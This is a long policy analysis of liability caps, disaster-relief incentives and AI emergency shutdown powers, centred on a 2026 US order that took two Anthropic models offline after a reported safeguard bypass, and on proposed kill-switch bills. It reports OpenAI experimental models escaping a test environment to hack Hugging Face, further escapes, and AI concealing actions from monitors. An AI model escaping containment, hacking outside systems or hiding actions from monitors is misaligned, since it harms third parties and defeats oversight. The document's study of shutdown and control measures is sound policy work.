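Since 1957 the Price-Anderson Act has limited how much the American nuclear industry must pay after an accident. The owner of each reactor buys private insurance. If the damage exceeds that coverage, the owners of all the reactors contribute up to $165.9 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16.1 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act*. No owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, according to the 2025 edition. Congress would have to approve any compensation above the limit, and the act does not specify where the money would come from. The Japanese government's estimate of the cost of Fukushima, which includes dismantling the plant, is roughly ten times the American limit.

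The cap is a subsidy because owners would otherwise have to buy more insurance. Estimates of its size differ widely. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that it was probably less than 1 per cent of the cost of electricity from a new plant. For a large reactor that produces 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year at a cost of 7 cents each, that is less than about $5.6 million a year. The environmental magazine Grist cites an estimate by the government's Energy Information Administration of roughly $30 million per reactor per year in 1991 dollars, or about $47 million in 2008 dollars, which is at least eight times as much.

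The estimates differ so much because they depend on accidents too rare for their frequency to be measured. Suppose a very bad accident does $100 billion of damage beyond the limit. The cap is then worth $1 million per reactor per year if such an accident happens once every 100,000 years of reactor operation, and $33 million if it happens once every 3,000 years. Insurers' reluctance to offer more cover does not settle the question either. Koplow, in *Nuclear Power*, a report for the Union of Concerned Scientists, points out that owners can buy far more insurance for damage to their own plants than the industry describes as the maximum for damage to other people.

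Whatever its size, the subsidy might still have little effect on safety. *Determining the Price of Price-Anderson* (Heyes 2002) argues that private investors generally choose sensible projects if they face the full consequences, and that the liability cap protects them from some of those consequences. But bankruptcy would limit their losses even without the cap, because a company worth $20 billion cannot pay $100 billion in damages. After an accident, the owners would also lose a reactor worth billions. Other companies would share the bill, which gives them a reason to watch each other, as they do through INPO. The cap therefore probably affects how many reactors companies build more than how carefully they run them.

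### Voters who reward relief

Governments can also neglect preparation because voters do not reward it. Healy and Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) compared county votes in American presidential elections with federal disaster spending. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on relief, but not where it had spent more on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra also estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage. The return on much larger spending would probably be lower, since a sensible agency funds the best projects first. But even a return of about $5 per dollar would mean presidents were spending far too little.

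Later studies suggest that voters are more attentive than "myopic" implies. Gasper and Reeves found that when a president refused a governor's request for disaster aid, the president lost votes and the governor gained votes. Bechtel and Hainmueller found that the German government's response to the 2002 Elbe flood raised the governing party's vote share in the flooded areas by about 7 percentage points that year. About a quarter of that gain remained in the 2005 election, and it was gone by the 2009 election.

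Researchers also disagree about why preparedness wins so few votes. Healy and Malhotra blame short-sightedness. Gailmard and Patty later built a model in which rational voters distrust spending on prevention because they cannot tell whether it is necessary or serves private interests. Anyone can see that people need help after a flood, but it is harder to tell beforehand whether a sea wall is wise or would just enrich a builder. If Gailmard and Patty are right, independent audits could make preparedness more popular, though they would do little to persuade voters who don't think ahead.

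Relief is not always popular, either. Voters seem to have less sympathy for bankers than for flooded families. Bian and colleagues found that German politicians avoided rescuing banks just before elections, perhaps because voters would rather have spent the money on schools.

National governments may also expect rescues. The Cato Institute, which is critical of public disaster aid, cites a study by Raschky and Schwindt of 5,089 natural disasters in 81 developing countries between 1979 and 2012. They found that past foreign aid weakened countries' incentives to protect themselves. Selection bias is a serious problem here, because a government too weak to build flood defences is also likely to need more aid.

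### Paying for losses and stopping the hazard

Most of this evidence concerns money that someone pays after a loss. An emergency order to close a dangerous plant is different, because the owner bears much of the cost of the order. Suppose inspectors watch the chemical plant from the earlier example and close it in time to prevent half of the accidents. The effect on the owner's care depends on what a closure costs:

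| | Average loss to the owner when something goes wrong | Value of the safety system to the owner, per year |
|---|---|---|
| No inspectors | $100 million | $3 million |
| Closure costs $20 million | $60 million | $1.8 million |
| Closure costs $150 million | $125 million | $3.75 million |

A cheap closure weakens the incentive to take care, as a rescue does, while an expensive one strengthens it, as a fine does. The levees and the fire crews are like the cheap closure because they stop a hazard at almost no cost to the people they protect.

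The closest evidence on interventions that penalise their targets comes from the fines that Dam and Koetter studied and from the forced closure of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, which achieved more than criticism from peers had. Both suggest that penalising carelessness encourages care, though neither involved emergency powers. People who don't bear the penalty might still become less careful. For example, a town near a chemical plant loses little when inspectors close the plant, so it may stop practising evacuations even as the owner becomes more careful. Studies of bank rescues therefore cannot settle whether powers to shut down AI systems would make AI companies complacent.

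### Which AI policies would resemble these cases

The evidence applies more directly to policies that would protect AI companies or their customers from losses:

| Possible AI policy | Closest case | Who might take less care |
|---|---|---|
| The state guarantees an AI company's debts | German public banks | Lenders, and then the company |
| A law caps what a developer must pay in damages | Price-Anderson Act | The developer |
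| The state compensates victims of AI-assisted cyberattacks | American flood grants | Organisations with weak security |
| The state defends private networks free of charge | Wildfire suppression | The same organisations |

In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief suggested that the federal government guarantee financing for AI chips, then withdrew the suggestion after criticism. Like buyers of guaranteed Landesbank bonds, lenders with such a guarantee would have less reason to check whether a company was taking reckless risks. But a company that expects large profits has a lot to lose from a disaster, so a small or uncertain guarantee might do little harm.

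A liability cap could reduce care more in AI than it does in nuclear power. A reactor's owner loses the reactor in a serious accident, while an AI developer may keep its model, its data centres and most of its customers after somebody uses the model to attack a hospital. Lawsuits would therefore make up a larger share of the developer's own loss, and a cap would remove more of its reason for caution. The Price-Anderson Act also creates peer pressure among reactor owners, which an AI cap would lack unless it made AI companies share the cost of one another's accidents.

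Lawmakers could make protection from lawsuits depend on precautions, like the rescue reserved for plant owners who bought the safety system. The RISE Act, a bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would give developers some immunity if they published technical information about their models. But publishing information is a fairly easy precaution that developers might take even without the immunity.

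Farhi and Tirole's collective problem could also arise among the customers of AI developers. If a model fails and only one hospital relies entirely on it, the government can leave that hospital to cope, but if most hospitals do, the government may have to keep the model running at public expense, even if its developer is bankrupt or careless. A hospital that had paid for a second system would have gained little from it. A remedy like Farhi and Tirole's would be to require backups in advance, starting with the hospitals, banks and power grids that a government would be least able to abandon.

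## The US order that shut down two AI models in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to cut off access to an AI model for the first time. It relied on an ordinary export statute from 2018 and did not declare an emergency. But the order worked like an emergency power, because it took effect immediately and needed no approval from Congress or a court.

### From voluntary review to shutdown

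In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. President Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under this framework, developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests to decide which models were capable enough to qualify. Trump specified that this part of the order did not authorise mandatory licences for new models.

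A week later Anthropic released two versions of a new model, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for cyber defence. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had helped to test Fable 5 and had approved its release.

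The government then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. From then on, it needed a licence to let any foreign national anywhere in the world, even one of its own employees, use either model. It reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council, a think tank. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone.

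Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who signed the letter, threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobedience. He also wrote that the requirement would last until further notice (Bloomberg, 2026), so the order had no sunset clause.

### The dispute over the danger

The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) compares the two sides' accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the bypass could turn the model into a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. A White House official called the order "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models.

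Anthropic replied the same evening with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), which described the bypass as narrow. The company said the demonstration it had seen revealed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. It also complained that the government had provided only verbal evidence. In later tests, Anthropic found that several weaker models, including one from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same flaws. The Amazon researchers had also obtained code that exploited one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration.

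Anthropic had a commercial interest in this conclusion, but its account has more support than the government's. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same argument in an open letter. Anthropic also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing unit, agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong. The government has published no technical evidence to the contrary.

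The best argument for the order is the risk of bypasses that nobody had found yet. Anthropic's tests measured only what the reported technique could do. The model behind Fable 5 was better at hacking than its competitors, so a bypass that removed all the safeguards would have been more dangerous than the same failure in a weaker model. Anthropic expects people to find such a bypass eventually. Officials who saw one failure three days after the release could reasonably have worried about others, but this would justify a pause only if they used the time to look for other bypasses.

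Political motives are also hard to rule out, though they would not mean the government was wrong about the danger. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in March the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities.

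### An untested legal basis

Lutnick relied on two powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second lets the Commerce Department tell a company that it needs a licence because an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries. Officials can do this in an "is informed" letter, which takes effect without public consultation. They had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

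The main legal question is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. A user sends a request and gets an answer but never receives the model. The department advised three times between 2009 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. The order also applied to all foreign nationals, although the military intelligence rule concerns specific countries.

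The government could argue that a foreign laboratory can copy some of a model's abilities by training its own model on a huge number of the original's answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this is enough, because the same rules exclude some releases of finished software even though people can reverse-engineer it. But Rozenshtein called the authority plausible, partly because some of a model's answers might themselves count as controlled technology.

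No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after access returned, according to the law firm notice Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). A short emergency order can therefore end before a judge rules on it, and the government can try to use the same power again.

### Access returns

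On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. In his letter lifting the controls, Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 would remain available only to approved US organisations.

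### Speed, reach and disruption

Officials contacted Anthropic on the Friday, and both models were offline that night. Anthropic could have shut them down just as quickly without an order, so the order mattered because the company did not agree that they should be shut down.

But officials acted so quickly that they had little time to check the warning. During the 1979 nuclear false alarm, officers checked their screens against independent radars and satellites within minutes. The equivalent check here would have been to test whether other models could do the same thing. If officials did this before 12 June, they have not published the results.

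The order also fit the threat poorly. It cut off Americans and people who defend computer networks, and it initially barred foreign researchers at Anthropic who might have helped fix the problem. Anyone who wanted only the abilities described in the Amazon report could still get them from other models.

Nobody knows how much harm the order prevented. If Anthropic's tests are right, blocking the reported technique prevented very little harm, and the order's benefit depends almost entirely on the chance of a worse bypass. For illustration, if an attack using such a bypass would have caused $20 billion of damage and had a 1 in 200 chance of happening during the shutdown, the order prevented an expected loss of $100 million. If the chance was 1 in 20,000, the expected loss prevented was $1 million.

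The disruption is hard to measure. *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* (Thubron) reports that Legion said losing Fable 5 threatened its survival. In India, *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable* (Kohli, 2026) said that businesses had built their work around a model that vanished overnight. This is probably exaggerated, because the public had used Fable 5 for only three days and Anthropic's older models remained available. The loss of Mythos 5 may have mattered more. Approved American organisations waited two weeks to get it back, and Axios reported that the shutdown also weakened allied countries' cyber capabilities.

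### From one order to routine approval

The order lasted 18 days, far less than the American emergencies that presidents have renewed for decades. Government influence over new models lasted longer. OpenAI had planned a general release of GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it released the model on 26 June only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said that such a process should not become the "long-term default" (RANE, 2026). By 8 July the government had cleared the model for a broad launch.

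Several analysts call this a licensing system in practice. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the treatment of Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. But the shutdown alone may not have caused the change. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) recalls a prediction from when Trump signed the executive order that the order's voluntary tests would amount to compulsory approval. The government might have asked OpenAI for a limited release even without the shutdown, although OpenAI had more reason to agree after 12 June.

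The government finished its voluntary framework around the start of August but did not publish it. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports that people in the industry worry that companies without a private briefing will not know enough to take part. A White House spokesperson said that the government need not broadcast even unclassified information to everyone. After the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued, officials withheld all 30 records they found, including a seven-page framework dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

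Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing detailed hacking tests could help attackers. But a company needs to know what kind of failure could lead to a shutdown, how much notice it would get and how it could appeal. Anthropic's private agreement with the government gives other developers little guidance on this.

The Atlantic Council proposes public criteria, a written finding that reaches Congress within 48 hours, and a 30-day limit on emergency orders unless new evidence justifies renewal. The time limit would not have affected the June order, which ended sooner. The written finding would have helped more by requiring officials to explain the danger while the models were still offline. Members of Congress have also introduced bills on the subject, including the AI Kill Switch Act.

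### Testing and reporting

Some changes since June could improve preparedness. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, quicker reports of serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it also began drafting a common scale for the severity of bypasses. The proposed scale has four criteria:

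- how much the bypass adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people can find it

By Anthropic's account, the June bypass would score very low on the first criterion, so an agreed scale might have prevented the shutdown. Such a scale would be useful in future cases with or without emergency powers.

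It is unclear how much of this improvement is due to the order. Anthropic had already worked with the government on testing for nearly two years. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that OpenAI submitted its Astra model for review and called the process "productive". But neither the companies nor the government have to publish results or disclose who took part. Some of the secrecy began before the shutdown. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that officials had already told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out the executive order.

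The order could also discourage companies from reporting safety problems. A finding by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, led to the shutdown of Anthropic's newest products. Another company in that position might report a bypass only to the developer, or not report it at all.

How the order affects developers' caution depends on whose account they believe. If they accept the government's account that the order came because Anthropic ignored a warning, they should respond faster to the next one. If they accept Anthropic's account, they may conclude that strong safeguards did not protect it and put more effort into good relations with officials instead.

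### Worries about dependence abroad

At the G7 summit in June, President Macron warned that the United States would damage American AI companies as well as foreign economies if it could turn off the switch "from one day to the next". National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* explains that Chinese models might benefit because users can download many of them and run them on their own computers, where no foreign government can switch them off.

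Chinese models were already spreading quickly because they were cheap and increasingly capable, so their popularity since June is weak evidence that the order drove customers away. More clearly, the order gave foreign governments and companies an example of sudden withdrawal to plan for. Those that respond by keeping a second supplier may also become more resilient to other failures.

### Comparing the order with a request

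This single case shows that the US government can take a leading AI model offline within hours and that such an order can end within weeks. We cannot tell whether the order made anyone safer, because we cannot observe what would have happened in those weeks if Fable 5 had stayed available. We also cannot use this case to separate the effects of the shutdown from those of the executive order ten days earlier, the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, or the rapid improvement in models' hacking abilities.

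The nearest comparison is GPT-5.6, which the same government handled differently two weeks later:

| | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Government's method | Licence requirement with penalties | Request |
| Timing | Three days after public release | Before public release |
| Who had access meanwhile | Nobody | A small group of partners |
| Length of the restriction | 19 days offline | About 12 days until clearance |

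The request caused less disruption, partly because it came before customers had started using the model. But OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so its cooperation does not show that a request would work without the threat of an order. To learn whether the shutdown improved preparedness, researchers would need to compare how often companies reported serious bypasses, and how quickly they fixed them, before and after 12 June.

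## Emergency powers proposed for AI

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its experimental models had left a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to restrict or shut down dangerous AI systems. Other federal bills and a Californian report propose similar powers, but none of these powers had become law by early December.

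The breach began when OpenAI prompted models to attempt advanced hacking in an internal evaluation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the system mostly did what OpenAI told it to do. But the hacking was supposed to stay inside the test. More escapes followed, and by November the governor of California was citing dozens of incidents in which models had left test environments and exploited weaknesses elsewhere, as Random Lengths News reports in *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

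### Three American designs

The most detailed proposals are the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the FRONTIER Act and California's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and Trahan's office explains it in a *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). California's agencies wrote their report with outside experts. UA.News describes the report's proposed shutdown power in *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

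| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | California's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An incident that has already occurred, such as 10 deaths, $100 million in damage or a loss of control | A present or impending risk of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control |
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce | State officials |
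| Range of orders | From blocking accounts to full shutdown, in proportion to the incident | Restricting or suspending development, release or internal use | The least restrictive measure that removes the threat |
| Review | Appeal to the department, which does not suspend the order, then a federal appeals court | Fast hearing at which the government must justify the order, then federal courts | Courts, which may pause an order that is already in force |
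| Expiry | None | 45 days for a provisional order and 90 for a final one, renewable on a fresh finding | When the danger has passed |
| Duty afterwards | Report to Congress on the order | Every order goes to Congress, with reports on the power twice a year | State inquiry and updated safety guidance |

The Kill Switch Act would apply to AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, if a company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them the previous year. The company would have to keep the ability to stop a system from answering, cut off users or shut it down. When writing the rules, the department would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the system, disabling one ability or moving customers to an older version. The company would carry out each order, so the government would not control the system directly, as Anadolu Agency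 notes in *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. Defying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and no answer within five days would count as a refusal. The company would have 60 days from the order to go to the appeals court, and the bill does not prevent that court from pausing the order. On 26 November the bill was still in committee, though Lieu wants a vote before this Congress ends on 3 January. House Democrats elected him to their fourth-highest post on 18 November, which may help the bill in the next Congress if this one does not pass it.

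The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) relies more on outside experts. The bill would require the largest developers to hire licensed auditors. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Each order would have to state what the developer must do to get it lifted.

Anthropic has privately circulated a draft with similar thresholds but a much stronger check, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to suspend a model. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this requirement, having lost two models to a Commerce Department order in June, but a judge might also catch an official's mistake. Going to court would probably delay a suspension by hours if the evidence were clear, and could delay it by days if the evidence were highly technical.

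The sponsors of a third federal bill, the SAFE AI Act, have published only an outline. The bill would provide "targeted emergency authority" for serious and immediate dangers, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs.

California's power is for cases in which a company refuses to contain a dangerous system, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). This limit is sensible because a developer that is already shutting its model down does not need an order. Because the power depends on a refusal, officials should put their request in writing, since the two sides may later disagree about who refused what, as they did in June.

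In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers to build a kill switch. He asked for the new recommendations in September 2026, after the escapes (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The report is not binding. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to put "real shutdown authority into law".

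### China and Britain

China's 2025 national emergency plan includes AI among the risks that officials should prepare for, and the general Emergency Response Law governs what they may do. That law already contains two of California's recommendations. When officials can choose among several measures, they must pick the one that best protects people's rights and interests, and after an incident they must investigate the causes and draw lessons. An earlier version of the law imposed the same duties throughout China's three years of strict COVID-19 controls. Such duties probably restrain officials only if someone outside the chain of command can enforce them.

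In Britain, a proposed amendment would create an emergency power specific to AI, but ministers already have a broad one under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. They can issue emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare and existing law would be too slow or too weak. The regulations lapse seven days after they reach Parliament unless both houses approve them, and after 30 days at the latest, although ministers can issue new ones. An AI-specific law could also require companies to prepare for a shutdown beforehand, which the 2004 act does not. A developer that has never worked out how to shut down a model could not carry out an order to do so within an hour.

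### Emergencies the triggers would miss

The sponsors of the Kill Switch Act cited the Hugging Face breach and the Anthropic models that the Commerce Department restricted in June when they introduced the bill, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An 'AI Kill Switch'*. The bill might not cover either case. The breach began in a test, and the bill excludes incidents during structured testing. A court might decide that a test ends when the model escapes, because the bill describes one common kind of testing as taking place in a controlled environment. The breach also involved a model that OpenAI had not released, whereas the bill applies to systems that a company offers to others. In the Anthropic case, researchers had demonstrated a way around a model's safeguards, but nobody had reported an actual incident.

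The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the breach, which helps explain the poor fit. The date also weakens the criticism in Reason that the bill may be a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident.

In other respects the triggers are too broad. One is that a system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitor, which might include a coding assistant that concealed a trivial shortcut. Another is that a system pursues a goal its developer did not intend, which might include a chatbot that had learned to flatter its users. In such cases, the only real limit on the order would be the requirement that the response be proportionate.

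The FRONTIER Act avoids some of these problems because it covers internal use and dangers that have not yet caused harm. But its threshold is high. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would meet it only if officials could show the same model was likely to do something far worse.

The Cato Institute warns that state governors' general emergency powers have vague triggers. Many states let a governor declare an emergency over almost any man-made threat to life or property, and then suspend regulations or seize property. Cato wants governors to use these powers on AI only after objective findings, for example by a technical body independent of the company involved. It would not accept public anxiety, or a laboratory's warning that nobody else had examined, as grounds for an emergency.

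When real emergencies are rare, requiring a second test before acting can prevent many unjustified orders. Suppose officials receive 1,000 warnings, of which 10 are real. A test correctly flags 90 per cent of the real warnings but also flags 5 per cent of the false ones, so it flags 9 real warnings and about 50 false ones. An order based on that test alone would be justified about 15 per cent of the time. If officials act only when a second, independent test of the same accuracy agrees, the figure rises to about 77 per cent, but they miss about one more real emergency. Requiring the second test is worthwhile when an order does great harm, but not when the emergency could kill everyone.

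Officials also have to learn of an incident before they can order anything. The Kill Switch Act would give companies 15 days to report one, which is far too long for the department to stop an attack in progress. The changes proposed in California's report would cut the state's 15-day limit to 48 hours, or 24 hours if a catastrophe is imminent, according to the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan. As with Britain's late lockdown, getting information earlier may help more than having wider powers.

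### Thierer's objections

Thierer thinks the government is very unlikely to be able to stop a cyber intrusion with such an order and is more likely to misuse the power. He also expects the rules to create "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies do what the law requires and stop competing to be safer.

Thierer's worry that companies will settle at a legal baseline is plausible, but the effect on risk depends on which companies cause most of it. Suppose five companies' safety efforts score 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and a law requires at least 5. In Thierer's worst case, all five settle at 5, so the average falls from 6 to 5 but the weakest company improves from 2 to 5. This reduces the danger if a catastrophe is most likely to start at the weakest company, and increases it if the leading company has by far the most dangerous models. Companies also do not always stop at the legal minimum.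 INPO pressed American nuclear plants to exceed it, though their operators had unusual reasons to care about each other's accidents.

The baseline objection applies more to safety standards than to shutdown orders. An order that forces a company to withdraw its main product for a month should encourage care, like the expensive closure of the chemical plant in the earlier example.

Thierer's doubt about effectiveness is harder to answer, because an American order cannot shut down a Chinese company's servers, and California's report acknowledges that models already running on independent servers are hard to disable. Shutdown powers therefore work best against a system that its developer still hosts. The report proposes that developers plan with cloud providers how to halt training and disable agents (AI systems that act on their own), and that independent experts regularly test those plans.

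A shutdown mechanism could itself be attacked. According to Reason, a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" failed partly because critics feared a single point of failure. If hospitals depend on a model, a forged order to shut it down could do as much damage as an attack on the model itself. Like the controls on nuclear weapons, the mechanism must always respond to a genuine order and never to a false one. It helps to have the companies carry out the orders, provided they can check who sent them.

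### Defined powers and improvised ones

Supporters of these bills can reply that without a defined power, the government will improvise one. In June the Commerce Department shut down two models under an export law that Congress had not written for the purpose. Lieu says he wants the government to have "clear authority and process". Cato, which is much more suspicious of emergency powers, agrees that lawmakers should set the rules before anyone is tempted to abuse the powers. The Council of Europe's constitutional advisers also recommended drafting emergency decrees in calm times.

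A new emergency power with strong safeguards helps only if governments use it instead of existing powers with weaker ones. Britain responded to COVID-19 under its public health law, which gave Parliament 28 days to approve urgent rules, rather than under the stricter Civil Contingencies Act 2004. South Africa's constitution requires parliament to approve any long state of emergency, but during the pandemic the government instead declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute, and a minister extended it for about two years. Bjørnskov and Voigt found the same kind of substitution when they compared countries' pandemic responses.

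The FRONTIER Act's emergency section would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a leading model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Kill Switch Act has no such limit, so the Commerce Department could also keep using export controls. Even under the FRONTIER Act, officials could restrict a model outside that section by giving a different reason, such as the risk of foreign military use that the Commerce Secretary cited in June.

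### Ending an order

The Kill Switch Act's clearest flaw is that its orders have no expiry date. An order could stay in force for years after the danger had passed unless the department withdrew it or a court struck it down. Cato proposes that a governor's declaration lapse within a short period, such as 14 days, unless the legislature approves it, and that each renewal require a new vote and new evidence. Under a similar federal rule, the June order would have needed approval from Congress by 26 June, four days before the government lifted it.

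Sunset clauses differ mainly in who can renew the power. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could renew the power only by making a new finding, which courts could review. That is stricter than the rule for American national emergencies, but nobody outside the executive would have to approve the renewal.

Cato also cites a Model State Emergency Powers Act, which tells governors to consult the public health authority before declaring an emergency. The wording matches the Model State Emergency Health Powers Act, which public health lawyers drafted for the states in 2001. The 2001 act has two weaknesses that an AI version should avoid. First, governors can skip the consultation when they have to act promptly, which they can claim in almost any emergency. Second, declarations end after 30 days, but the governor can renew them without the legislature's approval, and the legislature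 has to vote to stop the emergency. Under Cato's proposal, the emergency ends if the legislature does nothing.

The law professor Bruce Ackerman suggested a stronger rule in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), which he wrote with terrorist attacks in mind. The executive could act alone for a week or so. A simple majority of the legislature could then continue the emergency for about two months. Each further two-month extension would need a larger majority, first 60 per cent, then 70, then 80. In the 100-member US Senate, the required votes would rise from 51 to 80 in about six months, after which any 21 senators could end the emergency by refusing to extend it.

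Under Ackerman's rule, the governing party cannot prolong an emergency by itself. The rule hardly restricts the government early on, when the danger is least clear and speed matters most, but later requires it to persuade its opponents, who have the most to fear from abuse. But a small minority could end powers that people still needed, for instance in the second year of a pandemic. The rule therefore works only if lawmakers can pass ordinary legislation for dangers that last. An AI model that is still too dangerous to release after six months probably needs a permanent rule anyway.

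South Africa's constitution has a milder version, in which the first extension needs a majority and later ones need 60 per cent. The government used a different law during COVID-19, which suggests that demanding renewal rules can push officials towards easier powers. This is another reason to combine an expiry date with a clause that prevents officials from using other powers instead.

### The evidence behind each feature

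Nobody has tested any of these designs on AI. For some features there is relevant evidence from other emergencies, while others rest on argument alone:

| Feature | Closest evidence | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Independent confirmation before an order | Separate sensors exposed the false nuclear alarm of 1979, and outside experts corrected the hydrogen-bubble error at Three Mile Island | Good, from cases |
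| Narrow list of powers | More people died in disasters where constitutions gave the executive more power | Weak correlation |
| Numerical thresholds for harm | None for any particular number | Argument alone |
| Least restrictive measure | Hasty evacuation killed frail patients near Fukushima | Some, from cases |
| Order in force during review | Delay cost lives in Britain in March 2020 | Indirect |
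| Court review | Democracies with independent high courts abused emergencies less | Correlation |
| Expiry that the executive can renew | Half of America's renewed emergencies are more than 11 years old | Evidence that it often fails |
| Expiry unless the legislature votes | No comparison of how long such emergencies last | Mostly argument |
| Rising majorities | No test of Ackerman's full rule | Argument alone |
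| Inquiry after each order | Independent inquiries found serious faults after Three Mile Island and COVID-19 | Some, if independent |

The case for independent confirmation is the strongest because the nuclear examples show how it works. In both, people with separate information corrected a specific mistake within minutes or days. The FRONTIER Act's auditors could do the same for AI if they run their own tests. They would be less useful if they relied on the developer's results or feared losing its business. California's report suggests that the state might assign auditors to companies, which would reduce that fear.

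Sagan argued that organisations are poor at learning from their own near-accidents, which qualifies the evidence on inquiries. California would give the inquiry to its Office of Emergency Services. If that office also helped to decide on the order, it would be judging its own work. The Kill Switch Act requires even less, as its report to Congress need only cover the incident, the reasons for the order, the actions ordered and the company concerned. The department would have to verify that the company had complied, but nobody would have to find out whether the order had reduced the danger.

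Numerical thresholds deserve scepticism despite their precision. The Kill Switch Act uses 10 deaths and the FRONTIER Act uses 50, and no study indicates that either is better. A number makes it easier for a court to check a claim about past harm, but it helps much less with future harm, because officials would have to predict whether an unprecedented attack would kill 40 people or 60.

### Preparing to live without a model

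Gruetzemacher argued in May 2026 that a society can order an AI shutdown more readily if it can withstand one.

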